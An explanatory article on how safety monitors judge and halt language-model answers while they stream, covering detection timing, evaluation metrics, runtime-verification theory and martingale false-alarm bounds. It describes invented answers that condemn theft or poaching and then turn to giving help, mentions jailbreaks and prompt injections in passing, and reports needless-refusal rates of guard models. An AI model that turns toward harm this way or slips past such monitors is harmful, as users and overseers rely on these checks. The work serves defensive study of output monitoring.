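# Deciding When to Halt a Language Model Partway Through Its Generation

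## Where an answer can be checked while it is being written

Halting a language model partway means cutting off its answer before it is complete, usually because a second program, called a monitor, has classified the text as harmful or about to become so. "Harmful" here means anything that breaks the provider's rules, such as instructions for a crime. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce an answer in small pieces, in order, and most chat services show each piece to the user as soon as it exists. The monitor has to work during the seconds it takes to produce the answer. It has less text to go on than a moderator who sees the whole answer, and stopping the model can't undo what the user has already read. A monitor can also stop an agent, a model that carries out a task in many steps, when its run is going wrong.

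### One token at a time

The pieces are tokens, each a word or part of a word. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, estimates that 100 tokens come to about 75 English words. To produce the next token, the model takes in the user's prompt and everything it has produced so far (the prefix) and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A random draw from those probabilities picks one. The program adds it to the prefix and runs the computation again, until the answer ends. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, write the step as

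$$y_t \sim p(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where x is the prompt, y_t is token number t, and y_{<t} stands for all the tokens before it.

Because each step is a draw, the same model can give the same prompt a safe answer on one occasion and a harmful one on the next. An invented case shows how. A user asks how the security tags on clothes work and how people get them off. The model begins:

> Taking clothes from a shop without paying is theft, and it can end in a criminal record. Shops fasten a plastic tag to each garment, and a pair of gates at the door sounds an alarm when a tag passes between them. Staff remove the tag at the till. However,

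That is about 60 tokens. Suppose the model now gives "the" a probability of 0.7 and "if" a probability of 0.1. In what we will call the educational answer, the model samples "the", continues "the tag is only one of the things a shop relies on", and goes on to discuss radio gates, cameras and what theft costs a business. In the turning answer, it samples "if", continues "if you have already made up your mind, here is how to get the tag off at home without tearing the cloth or spilling the dye", and then lists the steps.

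Suppose both answers are 300 tokens long. In the answer that turns harmful, the announcement ends at token 90 and the first usable step starts at token 91. Token 91 is the onset, the first point at which the content is harmful, though a stricter judge might place the onset at the announcement. The two texts are identical at token 60, so a monitor that reads only the text must either stop both there or let both continue.

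A model's answer can begin by condemning a harmful act and then offer help with it. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) quote an example in *From Judgment to Interference*, in which an answer about poaching calls it illegal and damaging to local communities and then, after a "However", offers a step-by-step guide.

A service can wait for the last token and send the whole answer at once, as OpenAI's API does by default. It can also stream the answer, showing the user the beginning while the model generates the rest. Streaming shortens the time users spend looking at a blank screen, which they dislike. *DiSCo* (Sun, Wang and Lai, 2025) reports waits for the first token alone of a few hundred milliseconds to over ten seconds. It also reports that people aged 25 to 44 read 4 to 5 tokens per second, slower than every system it measured generates them. At that speed, reading a 300-token answer takes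 60 to 75 seconds, while a model producing 50 tokens per second finishes it in six. The model is therefore usually well ahead of the reader, and a monitor can use some of that lead to check the answer before anyone notices a delay.

### Before, during or after

The check that takes the least compute reads only the prompt and refuses before the model generates anything, but it also refuses some prompts that would have received a safe answer. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, tried to measure how common such prompts are. They gave 6,000 prompts to seven models that anyone can download, and had another language model judge whether each answer complied with a malicious intent. The prompts' source datasets labeled 53% of them "malicious", but only 8.5% drew a harmful answer from any of the seven models.

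That gap probably overstates the waste. Only 520 of the 3,178 malicious prompts come from AdvBench, a collection of plainly harmful instructions. The rest are prompt injections, texts written to make a model ignore its earlier instructions, and a model can fall for one without writing anything harmful. The evidence is stronger that a prompt's effect depends heavily on the model. Of the 509 prompts that produced harmful output from at least one of the seven models, 159 did so with exactly one and only 18 with all seven. A filter given only the prompt cannot distinguish these cases.

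Full detection, at the other end, judges an answer only once it is complete. The monitor then has all the evidence, but the service must either give up streaming and hold the whole answer back until the check is done, or show the tokens as they come and withdraw them later. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) says the second option creates an "exposure window". *DeepSeek is the hottest new AI chatbot* (Meyer, 2025) reported an example from January 2025, in which the Chinese company's chatbot would start typing out an account of the Tiananmen Square massacre, then delete it and replace it with a stock apology. The purpose was political censorship, but a safety check that runs after display has the same weakness, because the user has already read the text.

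Developers who build on these models must choose whether to show an answer before it has been fully checked. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking*, part of the documentation for a library of safety checks, describes both options. The default shows nothing until every check has finished, while a faster setting may briefly show forbidden content. Either way, the service pays to generate an answer that it may throw away.

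Partial detection falls between the two and checks the answer while the model is generating it. Yu and colleagues describe the whole range as a schedule, a list of the token positions at which the monitor runs. For a 300-token answer of 15 sentences, full detection runs once, at token 300. A monitor that checks every token runs 300 times, and one that checks at the end of each sentence runs 15 times. Frequent checks can catch harm sooner, but they use more computation, and many of them run before a sentence is finished.

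Partial detection is in commercial use. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, classifiers check the output of Anthropic's model Claude as it streams, and when they intervene, the response ends with the stop reason "refusal". Anthropic distinguishes this from errors that reject an input outright and from refusals that Claude itself writes in ordinary prose. According to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, customers of Amazon's cloud service can have each chunk of text scanned before the user gets it or in the background while the chunks go out.

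A monitor that decides early has to judge from incomplete evidence. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a monitor that cuts off a text about preventing overdoses at the word "overdose". The paper also tests two small guard models from the Qwen3Guard family on harmless requests that sound dangerous. The first model, which is built to judge complete texts, had a needless refusal rate of 26.2% when it read only the prompt and 17.1% when it read the prompt and the complete answer. The second, which judges the answer as it streams, had a rate of 28.4%, higher than the first model's rate from the prompt alone.

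Missing context may not explain all of that, because the streaming guard may simply have been stricter. It let through 17.2% of jailbreaks (prompts that disguise a harmful request), against 30.3% for the guard that read complete answers. A larger streaming guard from the same family reduced needless refusals to 11.4%, so many of them seem to come from weak monitors rather than from deciding early.

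### Four ways to get it wrong

A moderator that sees the complete answer can make two kinds of mistake. It can raise a false alarm, as when it blocks the educational answer about shop tags, or it can miss a harmful answer, as when it lets all 300 tokens of the turning answer through. A monitor that works during generation can make both mistakes, and it can also judge an answer correctly but stop it at the wrong moment. If it stops the turning answer at token 60, it has acted before the model wrote anything harmful. If it waits until token 150, the user may already have 60 tokens of instructions on the screen.

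Stopping too late is a failure, but whether stopping too early is also a failure depends on what the monitor is for. Kavumba and colleagues train their monitor to give a prefix a high score when its likely continuations are harmful, even if nothing in the prefix breaks a rule yet. By that standard, stopping the turning answer at token 85 is a success, because the announcement has already appeared. Stopping at token 60 is harder to defend. The educational answer has the same prefix up to that point, so a monitor that stops there is right about the turning answer only by luck and also raises a false alarm on the educational one.

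Tests of streaming monitors can hide this error. Kavumba and colleagues tested theirs on 813 harmful answers, and the first alarm came on time in 92.6%, late in 2.5% and never in 4.9%. The labels mark the sentence in which harm begins, not the exact token, so the researchers counted any alarm up to the end of that sentence as on time, even one on the answer's first token. In 91% of the answers the harmful sentence is also the first, so few answers turn harmful later and there is little room for a premature stop. The researchers measured false alarms separately, on harmless answers that share much of their wording with harmful requests, and found a rate of 4.5%.

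### Scores and measures

Most monitors score each prefix from 0 to 1, with higher scores for greater apparent danger, and raise an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 at three successive checks raise an alarm at the third. The simplest stopping rule ends generation at the first alarm, but Kavumba and colleagues wait for two in a row in most of their tests.

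Suppose a monitor checks 1,000 answers, 40 of which are harmful. It raises an alarm on 50 answers, 30 of which are harmful.

| Measure | What it is | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | share of alarms that are right | 30 of 50, or 0.60 |
| Recall | share of harmful answers that get an alarm | 30 of 40, or 0.75 |
| Miss rate | share of harmful answers that get none | 10 of 40, or 0.25 |
| False-alarm rate | share of harmless answers that get an alarm | 20 of 960, or 0.02 |
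| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 0.67 |

Two in five of this monitor's alarms are wrong, even though its false-alarm rate is only 2%, because harmless answers outnumber harmful ones by 24 to 1. Accuracy is even more misleading, since the monitor classifies 97% of answers correctly and one that never raised an alarm would classify 96% correctly.

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. Some researchers report macro F1 instead, the average of the F1 for harmful answers and the F1 for harmless ones. In the example, the F1 for harmless answers is 0.98, which lifts the average to 0.83. Scores also depend on the share of answers that are harmful. Li and colleagues report a macro F1 above 0.95 for their streaming content monitor, a classifier built for unfinished text, on a dataset in which 44% of the answers are harmful. The best classifier that Mishra and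 colleagues tested has an F1 of 0.81 on harmful answers, which make up 3.6% of its test set. These scores can't be used to rank the two monitors, because they are different measures taken on datasets with different shares of harmful answers.

All the values in the table are for one threshold. Lowering it catches more harmful answers but usually lowers precision. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) summarizes performance across all thresholds. For example, suppose five answers, ranked from highest score to lowest, are harmful, harmless, harmful, harmless and harmless. A high threshold flags only the first answer, giving a recall of 0.5 and a precision of 1. To catch the second harmful answer, the monitor must also flag a harmless one, so recall rises to 1 and precision falls to 0.67. The area is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.67, or about 0.83. On a large dataset, uninformative scores give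 an area close to the share of harmful answers.

Mishra and colleagues further trained Llama Guard, a moderation model, on prompts paired with complete answers. It reached an AUPRC of 0.885 when it saw both, but only 0.052 with the prompt alone, slightly above the chance baseline of 0.036. Prompts were more informative for four other classifiers with the same training, which scored 0.38 to 0.51 from the prompt alone and 0.65 to 0.71 with the answer.

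Detection delay, which none of these measures records, is how much of the answer has been written when a correct alarm goes off. An alarm at token 120 of the turning answer has a delay of 120 tokens, or 40% of the answer. The monitor that Li and colleagues built had an average delay of 18% of the answer. Yu and colleagues measure delay in sentences. Their monitor caught 90.5% of harmful answers within the first two sentences, but it also raised a false alarm at some point in 7.4% of safe answers.

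Both groups measure the delay before an alarm from the start of the answer. The alarm at token 120 comes 30 tokens after the harmful instructions begin, and this second count is the one that matters to whoever is responsible for what the user saw. The two counts can differ widely. A short delay from the start of the answer may mean that the monitor is quick, or only that the test answers turned harmful in their first sentence.

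## What an unfinished text can settle: results from runtime verification

At token 60, the text about shop tags can still become either the educational answer or the turning one. By token 120, the turning answer contains usable instructions that no later text can remove. Runtime verification, the branch of computer science that checks systems while they run, has an exact theory of the difference between an outcome that is still open and one that is settled.

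In *Runtime Verification*, Bollig (2026) contrasts the field with model checking, which explores every possible run of a known design in advance. Runtime verification can check the run so far without knowing the design. That suits language models, because nobody can list everything a model might write.

### Good and bad prefixes

Runtime verification theory was developed for systems that may run forever, so it treats a run as an infinite sequence of symbols. A language model's answers are finite, which changes the results considerably, but the definitions are simplest in the infinite case.

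Write Σ for the set of symbols, Σ* for the finite sequences of them and Σ^ω for the infinite ones. In an answer, a symbol can be a token, or a whole sentence tagged with the basic facts that hold of it, such as "contains a phone number". A property L is a set of infinite sequences, namely those that obey some rule. Bauer (2010), in *Monitorability of ω-regular languages*, defines the good and bad prefixes of L as

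$$\text{good}(L)=\{u\in\Sigma^* : u\Sigma^\omega\subseteq L\}, \qquad \text{bad}(L)=\{u\in\Sigma^* : u\Sigma^\omega\cap L=\emptyset\}$$

where uΣ^ω stands for all the infinite sequences that begin with u. A prefix is good if every continuation obeys the rule and bad if every continuation breaks it.

A monitor built on these definitions outputs "true" on a good prefix, "false" on a bad one and "inconclusive" on any other. "True" and "false" are permanent. If every continuation of u breaks the rule, so does every continuation of any longer text that begins with u.

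Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) argue in *The Infinite, in Finite Time* that "inconclusive" is better understood as the lack of a verdict than as a third truth value. In one of their examples, the rule is "at some point a holds, or at some point a fails to hold". Every sequence obeys this rule, so the verdict is "true" before anything has happened, even though each half of the rule is still inconclusive. With a different pair of inconclusive halves, the whole rule can be inconclusive too, so a service that runs one monitor per rule and combines their outputs can miss a verdict that the prefix already supports.

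The standard construction avoids this by working on the whole rule. It builds two finite machines that read the text in parallel. One tracks whether any continuation could obey the rule, and the other tracks whether any could break it. The output is "false" once no continuation can obey the rule, and "true" once none can break it. At run time, each machine takes one step per new symbol.

### Three rules for answers

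"Never prints a phone number" is a safety property, meaning that every text that violates it has a bad prefix. An answer that breaks the rule contains a complete number, and the prefix ending with that number's last digit is bad. No prefix is good, because a number could always come later. The monitor therefore outputs "inconclusive" until a number appears and "false" from then on.

When a violation becomes certain depends on how the rule defines a number. If the rule counts only strings of exactly ten digits, the tenth digit does not yet establish a violation, because an eleventh might follow and turn the string into an order number. The text becomes a bad prefix only when a character that is not a digit follows the tenth digit.

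The rule "at some point gives a helpline" is a co-safety property, the counterpart of a safety property. Every sequence that obeys a co-safety rule has a good prefix, after which the rule holds whatever follows. Here, a prefix is good once it includes the helpline. Until then, the monitor can't output "false", because the next sentence may give the helpline.

The property "every claim is eventually sourced" never gets a verdict while the text is unfinished. If a claim is still waiting for its source, the model may supply one later. If every claim so far has a source, the model may make another and never source it. Bauer's example, a system in which every request must eventually get an answer, has the same form.

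The sourcing rule and the helpline rule are both liveness properties, which means that every prefix has some continuation that obeys the rule. The helpline rule has good prefixes, but the sourcing rule has neither good nor bad ones. Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider showed in the 1980s that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, and Amjad and colleagues have since given a different, computer-checked proof. A house rule such as "no phone numbers, and every claim eventually sourced" combines a safety property about phone numbers with a liveness property about sourcing, and a monitor can catch violations only of the safety property.

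### When a verdict stays within reach

In 2006 Amir Pnueli and Aleksandr Zaks asked when it is still worth watching a run. On the usual reading of their definition, a property is monitorable if every prefix can be extended to a good or a bad one:

$$\forall u\in\Sigma^*\ \exists v\in\Sigma^* :\ uv\in\text{good}(L)\ \text{ or }\ uv\in\text{bad}(L)$$

AI researchers also use "monitorability" in a different sense, to mean how much a model's written reasoning reveals about what the model is doing.

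Pnueli and Zaks defined monitorability only for a property together with a particular prefix, as Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues (2019) point out in *An Operational Guide to Monitorability*. Later writers had to choose whether the condition must hold for every prefix or for at least one. The formula above requires it for every prefix. The looser definition admits rules for which a monitor can reach a point where no further text would let it give a verdict.

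Every safety property is monitorable. To prove this, take any prefix u. If every infinite continuation of u obeys the rule, u is good. Otherwise some infinite continuation breaks the rule, and by the definition of safety that sequence has a bad prefix x. If x is longer than u, x is a bad extension of u. If it isn't, u begins with x and is therefore bad itself. Swapping "good" with "bad" and "obeys" with "breaks" gives the proof for co-safety.

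Bauer proves that if L and M are monitorable, so are "not L", "L and M" and "L or M". Negation swaps good and bad prefixes. For "L and M", any prefix can be extended until L is settled. If L has failed, so has the combination. If L is certain to hold, the prefix can be extended further to settle M, whose verdict then decides the combination. The result for "or" follows from those for "and" and "not". Any policy that combines finitely many monitorable rules in these ways is therefore monitorable too.

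Monitorability is a weak guarantee, though. The rule "never prints a phone number, and at some point gives a helpline", which has the same form as an example that Aceto and colleagues use, is monitorable because any prefix can be extended with a phone number and so become bad. But a monitor can detect only violations that involve a phone number. A sequence that contains neither a number nor a helpline breaks the rule without ever having a bad prefix, and the monitor never returns "true" for a sequence that obeys the rule.

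The standard example of a non-monitorable property is "p occurs infinitely often". Whatever a finite prefix contains, the property holds if p repeats forever afterwards and fails if p never occurs again. So no prefix is good or bad, and the monitor always outputs "inconclusive". Researchers call a prefix "ugly" if no extension of it is good or bad, so every prefix here is ugly.

### How hard it is to tell

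A few lines of reasoning show which of the three rules above are monitorable, but the general question is much harder. Engineers usually write such rules in linear temporal logic (LTL), a notation with operators for "always", "eventually", "next" and "until". Bauer set out to prove that deciding whether an LTL rule is monitorable is PSPACE-complete. That would mean that the memory needed grows at most polynomially with the length of the rule, and that the problem is at least as hard as any other that can be solved within such a memory bound.

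One step of the proof relied on a published claim that an LTL rule can be tested for liveness within the same bound. The claim was wrong. *A Note on Monitors and Büchi automata* (Diekert, Muscholl and Walukiewicz, 2015) proves that testing liveness is EXPSPACE-complete, so in the worst case it needs memory that grows exponentially. The paper does not settle the exact complexity of deciding monitorability. That problem is PSPACE-hard and can be solved in exponential memory, and Bollig's notes of April 2026 give the same two bounds.

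The PSPACE-completeness result holds when the rule is written as a Büchi automaton, a finite diagram of states and arrows that accepts or rejects infinite sequences. Bauer shows that polynomial time is enough if each state has at most one arrow per symbol.

This computation matters less for answers than it may seem to, because it is done only once, before the monitor runs, and the amount depends on the length of the rule, which is usually a line or two. The size of the monitor can be a bigger problem, because the standard construction can produce a machine whose size is doubly exponential in the length of the rule.

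### Monitors that give only some verdicts

A monitor can partly check some rules that are not monitorable, so *Towards Partial Monitoring* (Ferrando and Cardoso, 2021) proposes keeping them and adding a fourth output, "give up", for ugly prefixes. Its example is a rover inspecting a nuclear site. Radiation may read low until it reads either high or medium. After a high reading, the rover must eventually go to a decontamination zone. After a medium one, it must keep returning forever to inspect the storage tanks.

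The monitor for this rule can reach a verdict on only some runs. After a high reading, it outputs "true" once the rover moves to decontamination. If something other than a radiation reading comes first, it outputs "false". After a medium reading, no verdict is possible, so it stops and frees the computer's memory. Ferrando and Cardoso's program checks each inconclusive state of the finished monitor for a path to "true" or "false", and the monitor stops in states that have neither. For the rule "always eventually inspect tank 1", no verdict is ever possible, so the monitor stops before the rover has moved.

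A similar policy could require an answer that opens with medical advice to give a helpline at some point, and one that opens with history to eventually source every claim. If the monitor gave up on a history answer, that would signal the service to check the rule once the text is complete.

Aceto and colleagues rank such guarantees from weakest to strongest. The weakest is soundness, which requires only that the monitor never give a wrong verdict, so a monitor that never gives any verdict is sound. A stronger guarantee requires that a verdict be possible on at least one run. Monitorability in the strict sense is stronger still and requires that a verdict remain possible at every point. A monitor can be guaranteed to catch every violation only if the property is a safety property. A provider that wants to catch every breach of a rule while the answer is still being written therefore has to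 phrase the rule as a safety property.

### Answers that end

These results all concern infinite sequences, and Amjad and colleagues advise keeping to them even though a monitor sees only a finite part. They argue that a logic of finite runs is a poor fit for a system that keeps running, because only the observation stops. A language model's answer, by contrast, ends when the model produces an end-of-text token.

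A small device brings finished answers into the theory: after the last token, add an end symbol, #, and repeat it forever.

$$a_1a_2\ldots a_n \;\longmapsto\; a_1a_2\ldots a_n\,\#\,\#\,\#\ldots$$

*First-order Temporal Logic on Finite Traces* (Artale, Mazzullo and Ozaki, 2022) discusses the same device in automated planning, where an "end" event holds forever once a plan is complete. We leave out sequences in which anything other than # follows #, because they don't count as answers.

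Any prefix u that has not ended can be extended by a single #. The only possible continuation is then an endless row of #, so the verdict on any rule about completed answers can no longer change. It is "true" if u obeys the rule as a complete answer and "false" if it doesn't. It follows from Bauer's definition that every property of completed answers is monitorable, including "every claim is eventually sourced". Aceto and colleagues state the same conclusion without the end symbol. They remark that all properties of finite runs are monitorable if a monitor can observe the end, and that the question of monitorability is then less relevant.

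Diekert and colleagues describe a closely parallel case, in which adding one letter that the system never uses to the alphabet makes every property of the old sequences monitorable. They call the resulting monitor useless because it only waits for a letter that never appears. The end symbol does appear, once in every answer, but a monitor that waits for it is doing full detection.

These results all depend on the monitor seeing the end of the run. Aceto and colleagues also study runs that may stop at any point without a signal, as when a connection drops. For such runs, a monitor can always give a correct, permanent verdict only if the rule is one that every run satisfies or that no run satisfies. This is because the run may be empty, so the monitor has to give its verdict before reading anything and can't change it later.

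The definition no longer distinguishes between rules about finished answers, so it is more useful to ask how long before the end the verdict becomes certain. For an answer of n tokens, let τ be the smallest k for which the first k symbols form a good or bad prefix, counting the first # as symbol n + 1. The three rules differ sharply in τ.

| Rule | Verdict certain if the answer obeys it | Verdict certain if the answer breaks it |
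|---|---|---|
| Never prints a phone number | at the end symbol | when the number is complete |
| At some point gives a helpline | when the helpline is complete | at the end symbol |
| Every claim is eventually sourced | at the end symbol | at the end symbol |

A monitor can detect a violation of a rule such as "never gives a usable step for removing a security tag" before an answer ends, but it can't be certain that an answer complies until the end, because instructions could appear in the last sentence. The turning answer breaks this rule. If its first step, which starts at token 91, is complete at token 110, then τ = 110 and 190 tokens are still to come. The educational answer obeys the rule, so τ = 301.

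By contrast, a monitor cannot establish that an answer breaks the helpline rule until the answer ends, and stopping it early for lacking a helpline makes the omission permanent. A length limit allows a definite verdict slightly earlier. If the service allows 300 tokens and a helpline takes ten, an answer that has not begun one by token 291 has already failed.

Rewording a rule can bring its verdict forward by much more. "Every claim has a source within the next two sentences" is a safety property, and a monitor can detect a violation two sentences after the claim. But the new rule is stricter, and an answer that lists all its sources at the bottom violates it. Ferrando and Cardoso note the same drawback for their rover, where a monitorable version of a rule may be less general than the original.

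### Harm that later text can undo

A verdict of "inconclusive" doesn't show how the answer would be judged if it stopped now, which a service may want to know. Researchers who work with finite runs therefore split it into two verdicts, temporarily satisfied and temporarily violated. A state is temporary if some continuation would reverse it. Along with permanent satisfaction and permanent violation, this gives the four states used in *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (2020) and still used in *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)* (2026). *LTLf and LDLf Monitoring* (2014) notes that a state can become permanent either because the run has ended or because the part already seen settles the rule.

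An answer temporarily satisfies the phone-number rule until a number appears, then permanently violates it. It can go back and forth on the sourcing rule, temporarily violating it at each new claim and temporarily satisfying it at each new source.

Some harms behave like the phone number. Once an answer contains a working step for stripping a security tag, or somebody's home address, no later sentence takes it back. Other judgements concern the answer as a whole, and later text can reverse them. Imagine that a user asks about home remedies and the model begins:

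> Some websites say that a spoonful of bleach in a glass of water will cure a cold. It won't. Bleach burns the throat and stomach, and people who drink it can die.

If the answer ended after its first sentence, a moderator could fairly call it harmful, because it would pass on dangerous advice without comment. The complete answer is a useful warning, so the violation was temporary and lasted one sentence.

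A latched verdict, one that later text cannot reverse, doesn't allow for this. Let H be the set of answers that a moderator would judge harmful if they were complete, and suppose that the monitor judges every prefix by exactly that standard and never errs. With latching, it flags an answer as soon as any prefix of it belongs to H, so the answers it flags are

$$\hat{H}=\{uv : u\in H\}$$

where v may be empty. It misses nothing, since every harmful answer is a prefix of itself. Its false alarms are the answers in Ĥ but not in H, and the bleach answer is one of them. There are no such answers only if adding text to a harmful answer always leaves it harmful. Latching therefore treats all harm as if it were irrevocable, and where that is untrue even a perfect classifier raises false alarms.

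Halting an answer makes the verdict permanent, because the sentence that would have reversed it never gets written. Kavumba and colleagues wait for two alarms in a row before halting. If the monitor ran once per sentence, that rule would not halt the bleach answer, but it would still halt an answer that takes three sentences to describe a myth before rejecting it.

There is still a case for latching. A user who closes the window after the first line about bleach never sees the correction. Users could also exploit a reversible verdict by asking for forbidden instructions followed by a paragraph condemning them. It seems sensible to decide whether to latch by type of harm. A usable instruction or a private address should trigger a permanent verdict, while a verdict on tone, framing or accuracy should stay reversible until the text that could change it has arrived.

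### Fallible facts and improbable endings

The theory assumes that the monitor can correctly identify which basic facts hold at each step. This is nearly true for phone numbers, since a pattern match will find most of them. Detecting whether text "contains a usable step" or "makes a factual claim" requires a classifier, and classifiers make mistakes. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes a system called TemporalGuard that turns the messages of a conversation with a language model into basic facts and then checks rules about the order in which those facts occurred. The logic guarantees the right verdict only if the facts are right, and if a misread fact leads to a permanent verdict, the monitor cannot correct it later.

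One could have a language model judge both the facts and their order. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) tested only the ability to judge order. The researchers generated artificial event logs with random attributes, so that a model could not guess from experience that, for example, a payment tends to follow an invoice. In one test they increased the distance between the relevant events, and in another they raised the number of rules to check at once from 1 to 20. They concluded that checking such patterns should not rely on current models alone, and recommended a formal monitoring tool for it. A classifier can read the facts while a small machine tracks their order. This removes errors about order but not errors about the facts.

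Rules about the order of events can also fail to help when the monitor's record lacks the information they need. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) ran recorded attacks on agents, taken from two public test collections, through a formal monitor. The recordings mostly lacked approvals, timestamps and changes of state, so a rule such as "no risky action without prior approval" was reduced to "no risky action". A list of forbidden keywords would have produced the same verdicts. Plain text similarly doesn't record whether a cited source exists or supports the claim.

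Even with perfect facts, certainty would be rare. The definitions of good and bad prefixes cover every possible continuation, and a language model gives almost every continuation some probability. Some services drop the least likely tokens before each draw, which rules out a few continuations. At token 90 of the turning answer, the model has just written that it will explain how to get the tag off at home. It could still write "but I can't help with that", so the prefix is not bad, even if 98 continuations in 100 give the steps. The verdict is still "inconclusive", as it was at token 60.

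Bollig notes that the classical theory assumes a system that might do anything at any moment. Knowing more about the system can let a monitor reach a verdict in more cases. *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (2025) studies Markov chains, which move among a finite number of states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Its monitor has no model of the chain. It uses the states visited so far and a lower bound on the smallest probability of any move, and it always produces "true" or "false" with a level of confidence.

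That works even for "p occurs infinitely often", because such a chain ends up moving among a set of states that it never leaves, where p either keeps recurring or doesn't. An answer never returns to an earlier state, because each new token makes a prefix that has not occurred before in that answer. The monitor therefore can't learn how the model tends to continue by watching one answer for longer. To stop the turning answer at token 90, before the first step is on the screen, the monitor needs an estimate of how likely the harmful continuations are.

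## The probability of eventual harm, and when it justifies stopping

Write V(t) for the probability that the finished answer is harmful, given the prompt x and the first t tokens:

$$V(t)=\Pr(\text{the finished answer is harmful}\mid x,\,y_1,\ldots,y_t)$$

V(t) is the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, given the prompt and the first t tokens of the answer. The model samples the remaining tokens, and a fixed judge decides whether the complete answer is harmful. V(0) depends only on the prompt, because the model hasn't generated any tokens yet. When the answer ends, V is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't.

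In sequential decision theory, a quantity like this is a value function. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) uses the probability of a safe finish, 1 − V(t). For reasoning problems, the equivalent is the expected quality of the completed answer. The survey *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes this as the best possible score for a prefix when a search commits to one prefix and returns one completion of it.

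Take the text about shop tags at token 60, just after "However,". Suppose that V would take these values after the next token:

| Next token | Probability | V after it |
|---|---|---|
| "the" | 0.7 | 0.01 |
| "if" | 0.1 | 0.85 |
| anything else | 0.2 | 0.04 on average |

V(60) is the average of the last column, weighted by the middle one, so V(60) = 0.007 + 0.085 + 0.008 = 0.10. A single token can then move it to 0.01 or 0.85. Jumps like this occur in practice. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) swapped single tokens for alternatives, sampled completions from each, and found places where the distribution of outcomes changed abruptly at one token.

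### "Will be harmful" and "is already harmful"

Many monitors estimate something else, namely whether the text so far is already harmful. The two can differ in both directions.

| Prefix | Already harmful? | V |
|---|---|---|
| Turning answer, token 60 | no | 0.10 |
| Turning answer, token 90 (help announced) | no | 0.98 |
| Turning answer, token 110 (first step complete) | yes | 1 |
| Bleach answer, after its first sentence | yes, as it stands | low, if the model nearly always goes on to correct the myth |

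Kavumba and colleagues illustrate the difference between existing and eventual harm with the prefix "To build a bomb, first you must". A detector of existing harm may pass this prefix because it contains no instructions yet, but V, the probability of eventual harm, is high if the likely continuations supply them. When no later text can undo the harm, the detector and V agree once the harm begins.

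A service that acts on V will sometimes cut off text that has broken no rule. When it does, it can't point the user to an offending sentence or find out whether that particular answer would have been harmful.

### A forecast without drift

The calculation at token 60 works at every token. The present value of V is always the average of its possible next values, weighted by the model's own probabilities:

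$$V(t)=\mathbb{E}\big[V(t+1)\mid x,\,y_1,\ldots,y_t\big]$$

A sequence with this property is a martingale, the mathematical model of a fair game. V can rise or fall, but its expected change given the prefix is zero, because V would already include any predictable rise.

This limits how often V can get high. Suppose a monitor stops the first time V reaches a threshold c, and otherwise lets the answer finish. Stopping a fair game by a rule that uses only the past doesn't change its average, so V at the moment the monitor stops or the answer ends still averages V(0). In the runs that reached c it is at least c, and in the others it is at least 0. Therefore

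$$V(0)\ \ge\ c\cdot\Pr(V\text{ ever reaches }c),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Pr(V\text{ ever reaches }c)\ \le\ \frac{V(0)}{c}$$

With V(0) = 0.04 and c = 0.5, V reaches the threshold in at most 8% of answers.

The false-alarm rate has a tighter limit, because many of the stopped answers would have been harmful. Among runs stopped at value V, a share V would have ended in harm and a share 1 − V would not, so there are at most (1 − c)/c harmless answers for each harmful one. Harmful answers make up only V(0) of the total. Dividing by the share of harmless answers gives

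$$\text{false-alarm rate}\ \le\ \frac{1-c}{c}\cdot\frac{V(0)}{1-V(0)}$$

which is 0.04/0.96, or about 4.2%, in the example. In the worst case, 10,000 answers produce 800 alarms, 400 of them on the 400 harmful answers and 400 on the 9,600 harmless ones. Einbinder and colleagues prove the same bound by a different route. They follow the odds of harm, V/(1 − V), divided by their starting value, show that this ratio is a martingale among harmless answers, and apply Ville's inequality, a general limit on how high such a sequence can climb.

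A monitor that computed V exactly would flag every harmful answer, because V reaches 1 by the end of such an answer and so must cross any threshold below 1. But the flag could still come too late to prevent the harm. For example, if V jumps from 0.1 to 1 at the token that completes someone's address, the monitor may raise the alarm only when the full address has already been generated.

The bound also holds for a mix of prompts, with V(0) replaced by the overall share of harmful answers. But false alarms won't be spread evenly across users. The limit is 43% for a prompt with V(0) = 0.3, so a nurse who asks about overdoses has much less protection from needless stops than someone who asks for a recipe.

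### Why a learned score lacks the guarantee

The true probability of eventual harm, V, is unknown in practice, so a monitor uses a learned classifier's score instead. Einbinder and colleagues warn that such an estimate may not be a martingale, in which case their bound no longer applies. For example, a classifier's score may rise at the word "overdose" and predictably fall two sentences later, but V can't fall predictably because it is a martingale.

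Scores are calibrated if they match how often harm follows, so that, for example, half of the prefixes scored 0.5 end in harm. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026) point out in *E-valuator* that even calibrated scores don't control the false-alarm rate of a monitor that checks repeatedly.

A hypothetical case shows how large the failure can be. A monitor checks each of the same 10,000 answers, 400 of them harmful, 15 times, but scores only the latest sentence. At every check it gives 0.5 to 200 answers, of which 100 are harmful, and 0.03 to the rest, of which about 3% are harmful, so it is calibrated at every check. But if the 100 harmless answers are different ones each time, it has stopped 1,500 harmless answers by the end, a false-alarm rate of 15.6% instead of at most 4.2%. The 4.2% limit doesn't apply because this score, unlike V, ignores everything before the latest sentence.

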